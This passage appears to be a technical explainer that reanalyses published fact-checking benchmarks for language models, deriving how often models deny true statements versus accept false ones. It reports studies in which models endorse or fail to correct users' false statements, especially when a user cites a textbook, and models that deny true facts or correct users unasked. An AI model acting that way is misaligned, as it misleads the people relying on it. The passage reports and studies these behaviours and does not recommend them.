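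Temperature also affects answers to open questions. Cacioli tried seven temperatures, and one Llama 3 model answered 59% of trivia questions correctly at the lowest and 34% at the highest. Discrimination and response bias, both measured from the model's confidence in its answers, also changed with temperature.

Finally, each rate needs its own confidence interval. For a rate *p* measured on *n* statements, the 95% interval is roughly *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). A rate of 30% is accurate to within about 2 percentage points when measured on 1,500 statements, but only to within about 24 points on 14 statements. The formula assumes that statements are independent, which isn't true of several statements about the same person or of 20 answers to the same question. To account for this, Laubrock groups related items, then draws whole groups at random with replacement and recalculates the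 result at least 1,000 times to see how much it varies.

### Recovering the two rates from FactCheck

Shami and colleagues built FactCheck, a test of 13,530 facts from FactBench, DBpedia and YAGO. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. All five models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind current systems, so their error rates are useful mainly as an illustration. Shami and colleagues report separate F1 scores for true and false facts, but neither error rate.

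Anyone who knows the base rate can work the error rates out. Let *E* be the share of all replies that are wrong. Rearranging the formula for F1 gives:

correct yeses = *E* × F1(true) ÷ (2 × (1 − F1(true)))

correct noes = *E* × F1(false) ÷ (2 × (1 − F1(false)))

These two shares and *E* must add up to 1, so we can solve for *E*. With a simple direct prompt on FactBench, GPT-4o mini scored 0.52 on true facts and 0.72 on false ones. The multipliers are then 0.542 and 1.286, so *E* is 1 ÷ 2.828, or 35.4%. Correct "yes" answers make up 19.2% of all replies. True facts make up 54% of the dataset, so the model denied true facts in the remaining 34.8 points, which is 65% of the true facts. Correct "no" answers make up 45.5% of replies, and 46% of the facts are false, so the model accepted about 1% of the false facts.

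All false-negative rates, false-positive rates, and values of d′ and *c* given for FactCheck from here on come from this calculation. Shami and colleagues did not publish them.

| Model (FactBench, direct prompt) | F1 true | F1 false | True facts denied (derived) | False facts accepted (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | 0.75 | 0.74 | 29% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 34% | 18% |
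| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.73 | 42% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.55 | 0.71 | 60% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.52 | 0.72 | 65% | 1% |

All five models leaned towards denial. Their F1 scores for false facts are almost identical, from 0.71 to 0.74, but the share of false facts they accepted ranges from 1% to 21%. The models that accepted fewer false facts also denied more true ones, so the two differences nearly cancelled out in the F1 scores.

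The F1 scores and the base rate are rounded to two decimal places, so each rate in the table is uncertain by about three percentage points. GPT-4o mini's false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4%. Sampling error adds roughly two more points to most rates.

Invalid replies are a bigger worry, because the calculation assumes that every reply was a yes or a no. With their more structured prompts, Shami and colleagues asked again when a reply broke the required format and marked it invalid if the retries also failed, but they don't explain how invalid replies affect the F1 scores. They also say that the hosted version of GPT-4o mini blocked some content on sensitive topics. Suppose 10% of its replies to true facts were neither yes nor no, and the scoring treated them as misses. The same F1 scores would then mean that it denied 52% of true facts and accepted 9% of false ones. It would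 still lean heavily towards denial, but less than the table suggests.

Shami and colleagues also sorted the errors of the four open models by type, which allows a partial check of the derived values of *E*. Their totals appear to come from the runs in which the models could consult documents, and the values of *E* for those runs match the totals to within 6% for all four models on all three datasets. For Gemma2 on FactBench, the calculation gives 277 errors and they counted 275. This suggests that invalid replies were rare in those runs, but it doesn't test the split between denials and false acceptances, and the direct prompt has no such check.

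### A low score with good discrimination

Shami and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that open models such as Gemma2 outperform GPT-4o mini when they rely on internal knowledge, but the derived error rates complicate that conclusion.

| Model (FactBench, direct prompt) | Accuracy | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | 75% | 1.35 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 1.90 | 1.32 |

Gemma2 gets more answers right, but GPT-4o mini may well be better at telling true facts from false ones. GPT-4o mini gets fewer right because its cut-off for answering "yes" is very high. If both models had their cut-offs at the midpoint, these values of d′ imply that the error rate on each kind of fact would be 25% for Gemma2 and 17% for GPT-4o mini.

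GPT-4o mini's advantage is uncertain because its false-positive rate is close to zero, where a small change in the rate makes a large difference to d′. If it accepted 4% of false facts, its d′ would be about 1.4, level with Gemma2's. Its *c* would still be above 1, so its strong tendency to answer "no" doesn't depend on the rounding.

On FactBench, a coin flip would get an F1 of 0.52 for true facts, the same as GPT-4o mini, but it would accept half of all false facts. A model can get the same F1 while accepting fewer of them, so a low F1 for true facts doesn't show that a model is guessing.

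F1 can also hide a change in which of the two errors a model makes more often. When Shami and colleagues gave Mistral a structured prompt with a few worked examples, its F1 for true facts rose from 0.68 to 0.81 while its F1 for false facts stayed at 0.73. They describe its performance on false claims as stable. But by the derived rates, Mistral went from denying 42% of true facts and accepting 14% of false ones to denying 12% and accepting 34%.

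Combining models didn't remove the lean toward denial either. Shami and colleagues had the four open models vote on each fact, with a larger model breaking ties. With the direct prompt on FactBench, the vote denied about 45% of true facts and accepted about 8% of false claims. A majority vote can correct a mistake that only one model makes, but all four models shared this tendency.

### What retrieved documents changed

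Shami and colleagues then let the models use web pages. For each fact, they searched Google with a sentence stating it and with questions about it. They removed pages from the fact's original source, such as Wikipedia, and gave the model passages from the ten most relevant documents. Because the models no longer relied on memory alone, these results show how evidence changes the two error rates. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of true facts denied and the second is the share of false facts accepted.

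| Model | FactBench, direct | FactBench, with documents | DBpedia, direct | DBpedia, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | 29% / 21% | 7% / 13% | 19% / 54% | 31% / 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% / 18% | 17% / 20% | 25% / 59% | 37% / 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% / 14% | 6% / 25% | 29% / 45% | 25% / 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% / 6% | 5% / 22% | 52% / 22% | 26% / 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65% / 1% | 11% / 7% | 60% / 20% | 37% / 30% |

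On FactBench, every model denied far fewer true facts when given the documents, but four of the five didn't get clearly better at rejecting false ones. Mistral and Qwen2.5 got worse at it and ended up leaning towards acceptance. It is unclear which way the other three lean, because rounding matters more when F1 is high, and the error rates with documents could be off by six or seven points.

The DBpedia results are less encouraging. With documents, Gemma2 and Llama 3.1 accepted fewer false facts but denied more true ones. Gemma2's d′ rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9, while its *c* moved from −0.5 to about −0.1, so the documents made it more likely to reject statements without making it much better at telling true from false. This may be because searches often found nothing useful about DBpedia's more obscure facts. Shami and colleagues suggest that DBpedia's great variety of relations made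 retrieval harder.

DBpedia also shows how much the base rate can make the two measures of lean differ. With the direct prompt, Gemma2 accepted 54% of false facts and denied only 19% of true ones, so its error rates lean strongly towards acceptance. Yet about two-thirds of its errors were denials, because 85% of the facts are true.

The same models showed the opposite tendency on FactBench, possibly because its false facts were produced differently. FactBench's creators altered true facts, whereas DBpedia's false facts are real errors that human annotators found in the knowledge base, which may make them more believable. The two datasets also cover different relations (10 in FactBench and 1,092 in DBpedia), so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

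### The misleading scores on YAGO

On YAGO, every model scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on false facts with every prompt. Shami and colleagues interpret this as "a strong model bias toward positive classifications", meaning that the models tended to call everything true. For the direct prompt, this interpretation doesn't hold in general.

YAGO has 1,386 facts and a base rate of 99%, so about 14 are false (anywhere from 7 to 20, given the rounding). A model that answered "no" to everything would identify all 14 but also deny about 1,372 true facts, giving it an F1 of 0.02 for false facts. A coin flip would also score 0.02. Even a model that identified all 14 and denied only 30% of the true facts would score just 0.06. Models that differ considerably in how often they answer "no" can therefore be expected to score near 0.02.

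The F1 for true facts is much more informative here. The dataset has so few false facts that accepting them hardly affects this score, so the false-negative rate, which is the share of true facts a model denies, is close to 2 × (1 − F1) ÷ (2 − F1). A model that said "yes" to everything would score above 0.99. GPT-4o mini scored 0.48 with the direct prompt, which means it denied about 68% of the true facts. Qwen2.5 denied 73%, Mistral 58%, Llama 3.1 45% and Gemma2 30%, so three of the five models denied most of the true facts.

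The reading fits better when the models had documents. Mistral then denied only about 7% of true facts, and its scores imply that it rejected just one false fact, so it seems to have said "yes" to nearly everything. Even so, most of its errors were denials. Shami and colleagues counted 108 errors for Mistral on YAGO. The dataset has at most 20 false facts, so at least 88 of those errors must have been rejections of true facts.

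## Which way the errors lean in true-or-false tests

Whether a language model more often accepts falsehoods or denies truths varies with the model and the facts tested. On one widely reported true-or-false test, older models accepted falsehoods much more often than they denied truths, while newer models made the two errors about equally often. A single model can also deny truths more often on one set of facts and accept falsehoods more often on another, as in the FactCheck results.

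### Older and newer models on KaBLE

The clearest comparison between generations of models comes from KaBLE, a test that Suzgun, Gur and colleagues introduced in *Belief in the Machine* (2024). They later published results for 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The test has 1,000 sentences from ten subjects, including history, literature, medicine and mathematics. Half are facts that the researchers checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and the other half are false versions of those facts with key details changed.

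Each sentence appears in 13 kinds of question, making 13,000 questions. Most concern what people believe or know. The simplest kind is just whether the sentence is true, and the allowed answers are "yes", "no" and "undeterminable". The averages in this table come from the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), and the results for single models come from Dolan's news report, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (2025). Both sources give accuracy, which the table converts into errors.

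| Models | True statements not accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Older models (average) | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Newer models (average) | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | just over 10% | over 50% |
| o1 | 5.6% | 1.8% |

"Newer" here means released from May 2024 onwards, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The group includes o1 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering. Both are now well behind current systems.

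Both errors became rarer, but false acceptance fell by 20 percentage points and denial by only about 6. Some of this is simply better discrimination. Computed from the average rates, d′ rises from about 1.6 for the older models to 2.7 for the newer ones. Response bias changed as well, with *c* going from about −0.23, a lean towards "yes", to almost exactly zero. If the newer models had kept the older models' bias and improved only in discrimination, they would have denied about 6% of true statements and accepted about 13% of false ones. Instead they denied 9% and accepted 8.5%, so they avoided some false acceptances at the price of some extra denials. (These are rough figures, because a d′ computed from average rates is not the average of the models' own values.)

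Individual models can lean one way even if the group average is balanced. On these figures, o1 leans towards denial, so some of the other newer models must lean less than it does or lean the opposite way.

### Is o1's lean real?

If the test had 500 statements of each kind, o1 failed to accept 28 true statements and accepted 9 false ones. This gap of 3.8 percentage points is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which statements the test included.

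A bigger problem is that, under the project's leaderboard rules, only "yes" counts as correct for a true statement, but both "no" and "undeterminable" count as correct for a false one. The figure for false statements therefore measures only false acceptances, while the figure for true statements combines denials with abstentions. If 19 of o1's 28 failures on true statements were "undeterminable", it denied 9 true statements and accepted 9 false ones, so its errors don't lean either way.

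The same rule affects the averages, since a model that often answers "undeterminable" loses marks on true statements but not on false ones. The rule can't explain the older models' lean towards acceptance, because removing abstentions from their 15.2% would only make denials rarer and widen the gap.

Dolan suggests that efforts to reduce hallucinations may have "overcorrected" and made newer models worse at confirming facts. This could explain o1's result, because training a model to avoid false claims might also make it less likely to say "yes". But the comparison doesn't test this idea, because older and newer models differ in many ways, including their size, their training text and whether they reason before answering. A test would need to compare the same model's judgments of the same statements before and after the training stage in question.

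Dolan also describes models as hesitating over possible misinformation and says that this leads to errors in identifying false statements. That doesn't fit the scoring of the simple question, which gives full marks for answering "undeterminable" to a false statement. Hesitation can lower scores only on true statements, so it might explain why o1 did worse on truths than on falsehoods, but not why GPT-3.5 accepted so many falsehoods.

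### Why GraphEval cannot show a lean

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger test, GraphEval (2024), on almost 17 million DBpedia triples. It covers three Llama 2 models and two Gemma models, all now very old. It includes both true and false statements, but its published scores don't show which error was more common.

For each model, they drew 2,000 true triples at random and made 2,000 false ones by replacing an entity or the relation with a random one. They asked the model about each statement three times and took the majority answer from "true", "false" and "I don't know". Asking a large model about millions of triples this way would be too slow, so they used these 4,000 answers to train a judge, a small classifier that predicts the reply from the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes while processing a statement. They then used the judge to estimate the replies for all of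 DBpedia.

The judge predicted the replies of all three Llama 2 models from the hidden states of the smallest one. This worked about as well as using the larger models' own hidden states, and on held-out statements its predictions for the three models had F1 scores from 0.85 to 0.93. The judge is therefore a fair predictor of replies, but its results for the 70-billion-parameter model are estimates based on the activity of the 7-billion-parameter one, not direct measurements of the larger model's factual knowledge.

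The correctness score works on one fact at a time. A model gets 1 for accepting the true triple, minus the share of its false versions that the model fails to reject, and a negative result becomes 0:

correctness = max(0, true triple accepted − share of false versions not rejected)

The final score is the average over all facts. Without the floor at zero, it would equal the hit rate minus the share of false statements that the model fails to reject. If the model never abstains, that share is the false-positive rate. "I don't know" earns nothing on a true triple and counts as a failure on a false one. The floor raises the average because a model that denies a fact and also accepts its false version gets 0 for that fact instead of −1.

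Truthfulness has the same formula, except that "I don't know" counts as acceptable for both kinds of statement. The next table applies the two definitions to four imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Correctness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "true" | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "false" | 0 | 0 |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0 | 1 |
| Flips a coin between "true" and "false" | 0.25 | 0.25 |

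A model with a low correctness score may be accepting falsehoods, denying truths, or abstaining. A model that accepts every falsehood gets the same score as one that denies every truth, even though they make opposite errors.

The results include a clear case of abstention. The first three columns of figures give the label counts in the sample of 4,000, and the last two give the judge's estimates for DBpedia.

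| Model | "True" | "False" | "I don't know" | Truthfulness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,901 | 1,545 | 554 | 0.965 | 0.516 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 2,100 | 1,796 | 104 | 0.979 | 0.959 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 338 | 126 | 3,536 | 0.993 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2B | 1,760 | 1,786 | 454 | 0.056 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-7B | 1,509 | 1,751 | 740 | 0.206 | 0.056 |

LLaMA-2-70B answered "I don't know" to 88% of the statements, so it had the best truthfulness score and the worst correctness score of the five. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at detecting gaps in their knowledge. That may partly explain the abstentions, but the smaller LLaMA-2-13B abstained on under 3% of the same kind of statement and still scored 0.959 for correctness. It would be odd if the larger model had learned so much less. Its abstentions seem to reflect how it responds to being offered "I don't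 know" as an option more than what it had learned.

The counts also don't separate true statements from false ones, so you can't calculate either error rate from them. It is unclear what they count, because Liu and colleagues define the label "True" as a right answer when describing the experiment, but elsewhere use it for the verdict that a statement is true.

If "True" means a right answer, LLaMA-2-13B was right about 2,100 of 4,000 statements, which is barely better than chance and very hard to reconcile with its correctness score of 0.959. If it means the verdict "true", 2,100 is about what an accurate model would produce on a test where half the statements are true, but Gemma-2B's score is then hard to explain. Its verdicts were split almost evenly, so even random guessing should have scored about 0.2, and it scored 0.024. It could have scored that low by giving nearly every fact and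 its false version the same verdict, or by getting most of them backwards. GraphEval shows how to test a model against a whole knowledge base, but it isn't evidence that models lean toward either denying facts or accepting falsehoods.

### When a user states the falsehood as a fact

In all these tests, someone asks the model whether a statement is true. In ordinary use, people more often mention a falsehood while asking for something else, and a model that would reject the falsehood in a test may not correct it.

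*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compares the two situations in seven models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Small 4, two sizes of Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 E4B and Aya Expanse 32B. The researchers took multiple-choice exam questions from MMMLU, a translated version of a standard test, and filled in each possible answer to get one true statement and three false ones per question. The sample has 179 questions in each of five languages (English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba), giving 895 true statements and 2,685 false ones. The false statements use wrong options chosen by exam writers, so they should be more tempting than answers swapped in at random.

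The researchers put each false statement to the models in three ways. In the first, the user just asks whether it is true. In the other two, the user mentions the statement as the topic of a request, either as a student who wants search terms for exam revision or as a professor who wants academic papers. A second model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then marked the phrases in each reply that objected to the statement or endorsed it.

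Most of the models objected less often when the user mentioned the falsehood than when the user asked about it. This gap was smaller for the two Qwen models than for the others. Across all models and languages, the models objected in 65.3% of their replies to students and professors.

The remaining 34.7% is not a false-acceptance rate, because a model that suggests search terms without commenting on a false statement hasn't called it true. The researchers also counted only phrases that an ordinary reader would recognise as an objection. A reply that gave the right figure without saying that the user's was wrong would not count, because annotators couldn't mark such cases reliably.

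However, the 65.3% includes some very mild objections, such as calling a false statement an oversimplification. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that objected said outright that the statement was wrong. Of all the replies to students and professors, 29.4% contained both an objection and an endorsement, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was 60.1%. A yes-or-no test can't record a reply that calls a claim insightful and then adds that most experts dispute it.

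Replies that object to a false statement only indirectly often fail to correct the user. In an experiment, 300 people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a model's reply. English speakers rated the statements inaccurate only 28.7% of the time after an indirect objection, compared with 46.7% after an explicit refutation.

The user in this experiment both asserts the statement and asks for something other than a verdict, so the results can't show that the assertion alone makes models less likely to object. But one part of the experiment varied only where the user claimed to have found the statement. Models objected less when a student attributed a falsehood to a textbook than to a friend. The statement was equally false in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model responds to the claimed source.

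### Correcting a user who didn't ask

Results from KaBLE seem to point the other way. In one of its tasks, the user says they believe something and asks whether they believe it. The right answer is always "yes", even if the belief is false. According to Dolan, GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2% of true beliefs but only 64.4% of false ones, and DeepSeek R1 did so for over 90% of true beliefs but only 14.4% of false ones. The models often corrected the belief instead of answering the question about the user.

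These errors are denials in a sense, since it is true that the user holds the belief, but they aren't failures to recall a fact. They happen because the model correctly classifies the belief as false and then responds to whether it is true instead of whether the user holds it. Models did much better when the believer was somebody else. Newer ones correctly confirmed that people such as James or Mary held a false belief in 95% of cases, compared with 62.6% when the believer was the user.

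Models corrected users too readily in KaBLE and not readily enough in *Pushback in a Haystack*, perhaps because the users asked for different things. KaBLE gives the model a false statement it can judge and asks a yes-or-no question, whereas a model can provide search terms without judging anything. The two studies had no models in common, so differences between models might also contribute.

Wording affects accuracy within KaBLE too. When the question changed from "Do I believe" to "Do I really believe", Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs dropped from 94.2% to 63.6%, even though the scoring for the second version was more generous, with "undeterminable" as well as "yes" counting as correct.

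Models also seem more likely to accept true statements when the user sounds confident. Suzgun and colleagues' leaderboard gives an accuracy of 92.1% on true statements the user introduces with "I know", against 85.7% on those without such a cue. That would mean the cue reduced failures to accept true statements from 14.3% to 7.9%, but the leaderboard gives the same 92.1% for confirming true beliefs, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

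The apparent improvement may only mean that models say "yes" more often to a confident user, without getting better at telling true statements from false ones. Testing this would require checking whether "I know" also makes them accept more false statements. KaBLE includes false statements in this form but doesn't score the answers, because the researchers don't assume that a false statement introduced by "I know" has a single right reply.

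### One model, four results

The tests used different models, but both FactCheck and the multilingual test by Park and colleagues included Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows its error rates in those studies, with the FactCheck rates derived from F1 scores as before.

| Test of Llama 3.1 8B | True statements denied | False statements accepted | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 34% | 18% | 0.25 |
| DBpedia | 25% | 59% | −0.45 |
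| Wikidata, in English | 20% | 30% | −0.16 |
| Wikidata, in Korean | 12% | 75% | −0.92 |

Llama 3.1 leaned towards denial on FactBench and towards acceptance on the other three tests, very strongly in Korean, so the direction of its lean depends on the test. A model's release date doesn't settle which way it leans either. Llama 3.1 came out after GPT-4o and would belong with KaBLE's newer models, whose average lean was close to zero.

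The results for OpenAI's models are not enough to conclude that its training pushes models towards denial. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly towards acceptance on KaBLE. Three later models leaned towards denial, but on three different tests: GPT-4o mini on FactCheck, o1 on KaBLE, and GPT 5.4 on the basketball scores that Davidson and colleagues used. Only GPT-4o mini's lean is solid, and its size is uncertain because the number of invalid replies is unknown. o1's lean may consist of abstentions, and GPT 5.4's is within the margin of error. These results are still a reason to run all these models on the same statements.

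### What the comparisons can attribute to a cause

To show that one condition changes which way errors lean, a study has to vary that condition and keep everything else the same. Some of the comparisons described so far come much closer to this than others.

| Condition | Comparison | Same models? | Same statements? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation of the model | Older and newer models on KaBLE | No | Yes | The lean towards acceptance disappeared |
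| Kind of falsehood | Random and related swaps (Park and colleagues) | Yes | Only the true ones | Models usually rejected related swaps at least as often |
| Source of the facts | FactBench and DBpedia (Shami and colleagues) | Yes | No | The four open models went from denial to acceptance |
| Popularity of the fact | Widely and rarely viewed subjects on DBpedia (Liu and colleagues) | Yes | No | No strong correlation with the scores |
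| Language | English and Korean (Park and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in translation | Far more false acceptance in Korean |
| User's request | Verification and requests for sources (*Pushback in a Haystack*) | Yes | Yes | Fewer objections to falsehoods |
| Claimed source | Textbook and friend (*Pushback in a Haystack*) | Yes | Yes | Fewer objections to the textbook |

KaBLE used the same statements and question throughout, so the change in results came from the models. It can't show which of the many differences between the generations caused that change.

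There is little evidence on how the difficulty of falsehoods affects the lean, so the effect remains uncertain, especially for large models. The comparison of FactBench with DBpedia can't isolate whether plausible falsehoods push a model towards false acceptance, and the small models that Park and colleagues tested mostly showed no sign of this. KaBLE and MMMLU use other kinds of falsehoods, altered facts and wrong exam answers respectively, and no model took both tests.

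It is also unclear whether a fact's popularity affects which way the errors lean. Liu and colleagues compared each triple's scores with the number of times people had viewed the Wikipedia pages of its subject and object, and with how many other facts in DBpedia mention them. They found no strong correlation with either, but their measure may have been too crude to detect one. They averaged the figures for the subject and the object, so a fact about an obscure person born in the United States would look popular because of the country. Several models also scored close to 0 or 1 for correctness, which leaves little variation for popularity to explain. Even a strong correlation would not have shown whether obscure facts lead to more denials or more false acceptances, because the score combines the two.

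Models scored better on triples about music groups and creative works than on those about areas and mountains. But these scores average correctness, truthfulness and informativeness (how often a model gives a verdict at all), so a lower score may mean more mistakes or more replies of "I don't know".

Of the conditions that shift both error rates, language has the strongest evidence of being a cause, because the same Llama model judged the same facts in English and Korean. In Korean, it was worse at telling true from false, with d′ falling from about 1.4 to 0.5, and had a much stronger bias toward answering "yes". Gemini wrote the sentences in both languages, so weaker Korean sentences could explain part of the drop in d′. Other models may also respond differently.

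In another experiment, *Pushback in a Haystack* changed only how the reply began. The researchers had noticed that the Qwen models, which objected to falsehoods most reliably, wrote "wait" in over 95% of their reasoning, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So they took 500 requests for each model and language and made the reply start with "Wait a minute". This could increase objections to false statements, and in English some models then objected as often as when a user asked them directly whether the statement was true. Some of the increase came with more objections to true statements. The opening words of a reply can therefore make a model accept fewer falsehoods but reject more true statements, without changing the facts stored in its weights.

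## Whether a "no" reflects knowledge or a habit of answering

The derived rates imply that GPT-4o mini denied about 65% of the true facts in FactBench. It may have learned some of those facts incorrectly. For example, if it learned the wrong birthplace for someone, it will answer "no" to the right one. But it may also answer "no" whenever it is uncertain. The response-bias measure *c* shows how strongly a model favors "yes" or "no", but not why. To find out, a tester has to arrange the questions so that affirming the same fact sometimes requires a "yes" and sometimes a "no".

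### Early evidence

The 2024 reading test by Song and colleagues came close to this. They took questions from StrategyQA, a dataset that requires several steps of reasoning, and wrote one statement saying the answer to each was "yes" and another saying it was "no", so one of the two had to be true. One question was whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT read a passage about quartz and judged both statements false, but no belief about quartz could justify both answers.

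| Model | True statements denied | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57% | 27% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 26% | 18% |

These rates exclude replies that gave no verdict, and all three models are now very old. ChatGPT nearly always gave a verdict, and the counts imply that it rejected both statements for at least 24% of the questions.

Two months later, Yu, Song and colleagues (2024) reported a similar lean toward "no" in *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment*, this time when models had no passage to read. They turned open questions into yes-or-no questions by adding a candidate answer, as in "What is 1+1? Is the answer 2?" Most models had high precision and low recall, meaning that their "yes" answers were usually right but they also said "no" to many correct answers. On MuSiQue, whose questions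 each combine several facts, Mistral 7B had a precision of 85% and a recall of only 42%.

On school maths problems, Mistral accepted 16% of the right answers and, judging by its precision, about 15% of the wrong ones, so its "no" had almost nothing to do with whether an answer was right. Gemma, a Google model of similar size, tended to say "yes" on the same problems. It accepted 84% of the right answers, but only 55% of the answers it accepted were right.

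### The negative attention score

Yu and colleagues looked for the source of the lean in the models' attention heads. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer has several of these heads, which set how much weight each earlier word has at the current position. The prompt told the model to answer Yes or No, so both words were available for a head to weight. The negative attention score of one head on one question is a sum over all positions after the instruction:

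negative attention score = Σ (weight on "Yes" + weight on "No") × log(weight on "No" ÷ weight on "Yes")

The bracketed sum is large when the head puts a lot of weight on the two words. The logarithm is positive when "No" gets more weight than "Yes", and zero when the weights are equal. At a single position, a head with a weight of 0.3 on "No" and 0.1 on "Yes" adds 0.44 to the score. A head with weights of 0.003 and 0.001 has the same ratio but adds only 0.004, because both weights are small. The model's score is the total over all heads.

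Across 1,500 questions, this total correlated with the model's confidence in "no", with coefficients ranging from 0.36 for Mistral to 0.63 for Gemma. Yu and colleagues also listed the 100 highest-scoring heads for general knowledge, maths and logic, and the lists overlapped by 74% to 80%, depending on the model. Heads that favour "No" regardless of the question look like part of a habit of answering rather than a store of facts.

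Correlation doesn't show that these heads cause the denials, but Yu and colleagues also retrained the heads on questions that the model had answered correctly in open form and wrongly denied in yes-or-no form. On MuSiQue, Mistral's recall rose from 42% to 59% and its accuracy from 65% to 71%. On the maths problems, recall rose from 16% to 78% but accuracy only from 50% to 51%, because the retraining had replaced a habit of saying "no" with a habit of saying "yes".

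Every answer in the retraining data was "yes", so retraining any set of heads would probably have caused some shift towards "yes". But they report worse results from retraining randomly chosen heads, which suggests that the high-scoring heads account for part of the lean but doesn't show how much.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

A model might habitually say "no" to every question, or only to those it can't answer. Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, used seven question sets to test this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o.

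The researchers first sorted the questions separately for each model, by whether it had the right answer, a wrong answer or none. For the three sets that already consisted of yes-or-no questions, the model chose between a statement, its opposite and "I don't know", with the options in three different orders. The researchers kept a question only if the model made the same choice in all three. For the four sets of open questions, the model gave its own answer or replied "Unanswerable", and GPT-4o checked the answer against the right one.

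Each question then appeared in two forms. The yes/no form might be "Would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan?" In the two-option form, the model chose between two lettered statements, that the top would stick out or that it would sink, so it could reject the claim without writing "no".

For each form, Song and colleagues calculate Δ, where a true item is a question whose right answer is "yes" and a false item is one whose right answer is "no":

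Δ = accuracy on false items − accuracy on true items

If the model always gives a verdict, this equals the denial rate minus the false-acceptance rate. A model that denies 40% of true items and accepts 10% of false ones has a Δ of 0.90 − 0.60, or 0.30. The negative bias score is half the difference between the two forms:

negative bias score = ½ × (Δ in yes/no form − Δ in two-option form)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means the model leans further towards rejection when it has to write "yes" or "no". The table gives each model's average over the seven sets, calculated from the published values of Δ.

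| Model | Has the right answer | Has a wrong answer | Has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

Four models and seven sets give 28 scores for questions where the model had no answer. Song and colleagues report that 85.7% of these, or 24, were positive. (Their detailed results give 23, but one figure for Llama disagrees with its published average, and a misprint there would explain both discrepancies.) But 22 of the 28 scores were also positive when the model had the right answer. Missing knowledge changed the size of the score, which was at least two and a half times as large for three of the models.

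Model size didn't predict the bias. The highest and lowest scores both came from the three small models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral, which are about the same size. The much larger GPT-4o scored in between. Four models are too few to rule out a weaker relationship.

### "Don't know", documents and reasoning

If a model answers "no" because it lacks the knowledge to answer, it should switch to "Unanswerable" when given that option. Song and colleagues asked the questions again with "Unanswerable" as an extra option. On true items in yes/no form where GPT-4o had no answer, 61.7% of its noes changed to "Unanswerable", compared with 33.6% of its yeses. All four models switched from "no" more often than from "yes" when they lacked an answer.

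GPT-4o's results were nearly the same in the two-option form, at 63.3% and 33.9%. It never had to write "no" in that form, so these rejections seem to come from a habit of rejecting claims it can't confirm rather than a preference for the word "no".

A drawback of the extra option is that models also withdraw correct answers. On false items where Qwen had the right answer, it withdrew 60% of the correct "no" answers it had given in yes/no form, while GPT-4o withdrew only 7%.

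Supplying a passage with the relevant facts also reduced the bias. On questions where the model had no answer of its own, the score dropped from 0.40 to 0.09 for Llama, from 0.28 to 0.10 for Qwen and from 0.21 to 0.07 for GPT-4o, while Mistral's stayed close to zero. This fits the idea that models say "no" because they lack knowledge, although a model given a passage no longer has to recall the facts.

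Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, usually raised the score. For example, GPT-4o correctly said that the author of the novel *Elizabeth and After* had attended the University of Toronto. When asked to reason first, it named the author, Matt Cohen, but said there was no widely available information about him studying there. It treated its failure to recall this information as evidence against the claim and got the question wrong.

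A higher score doesn't always mean more denials. With reasoning, Qwen's score on questions it had no answer to rose from 0.28 to 0.41, but its Δ in yes/no form fell slightly, from 0.83 to 0.79. The score rose because Δ fell much further in the two-option form. GPT-4o's lean did grow, with its Δ in yes/no form rising from 0.27 to 0.42.

### What the subtraction removes

Song and colleagues need the two-option form because of how they made their false items. GPT-4o wrote a wrong answer to each open question, and wrote another if the first matched the answer of the model under test. For example, the director of the film *Hotel by the Hour* comes from Austria. Suppose the false item names the United States and the model's own answer is Germany. If the model sticks to its answer, it will say "no" to both Austria and the United States. A model that does this on every question gets every false item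 right and every true item wrong, so Δ equals 1 even without a habit of saying "no".

In practice the models were much less consistent. For open questions they got wrong, the average Δ in yes/no form was 0.72 for Qwen, 0.41 for Llama, 0.12 for GPT-4o and 0.07 for Mistral. GPT-4o evidently accepted many correct answers that it had failed to produce.

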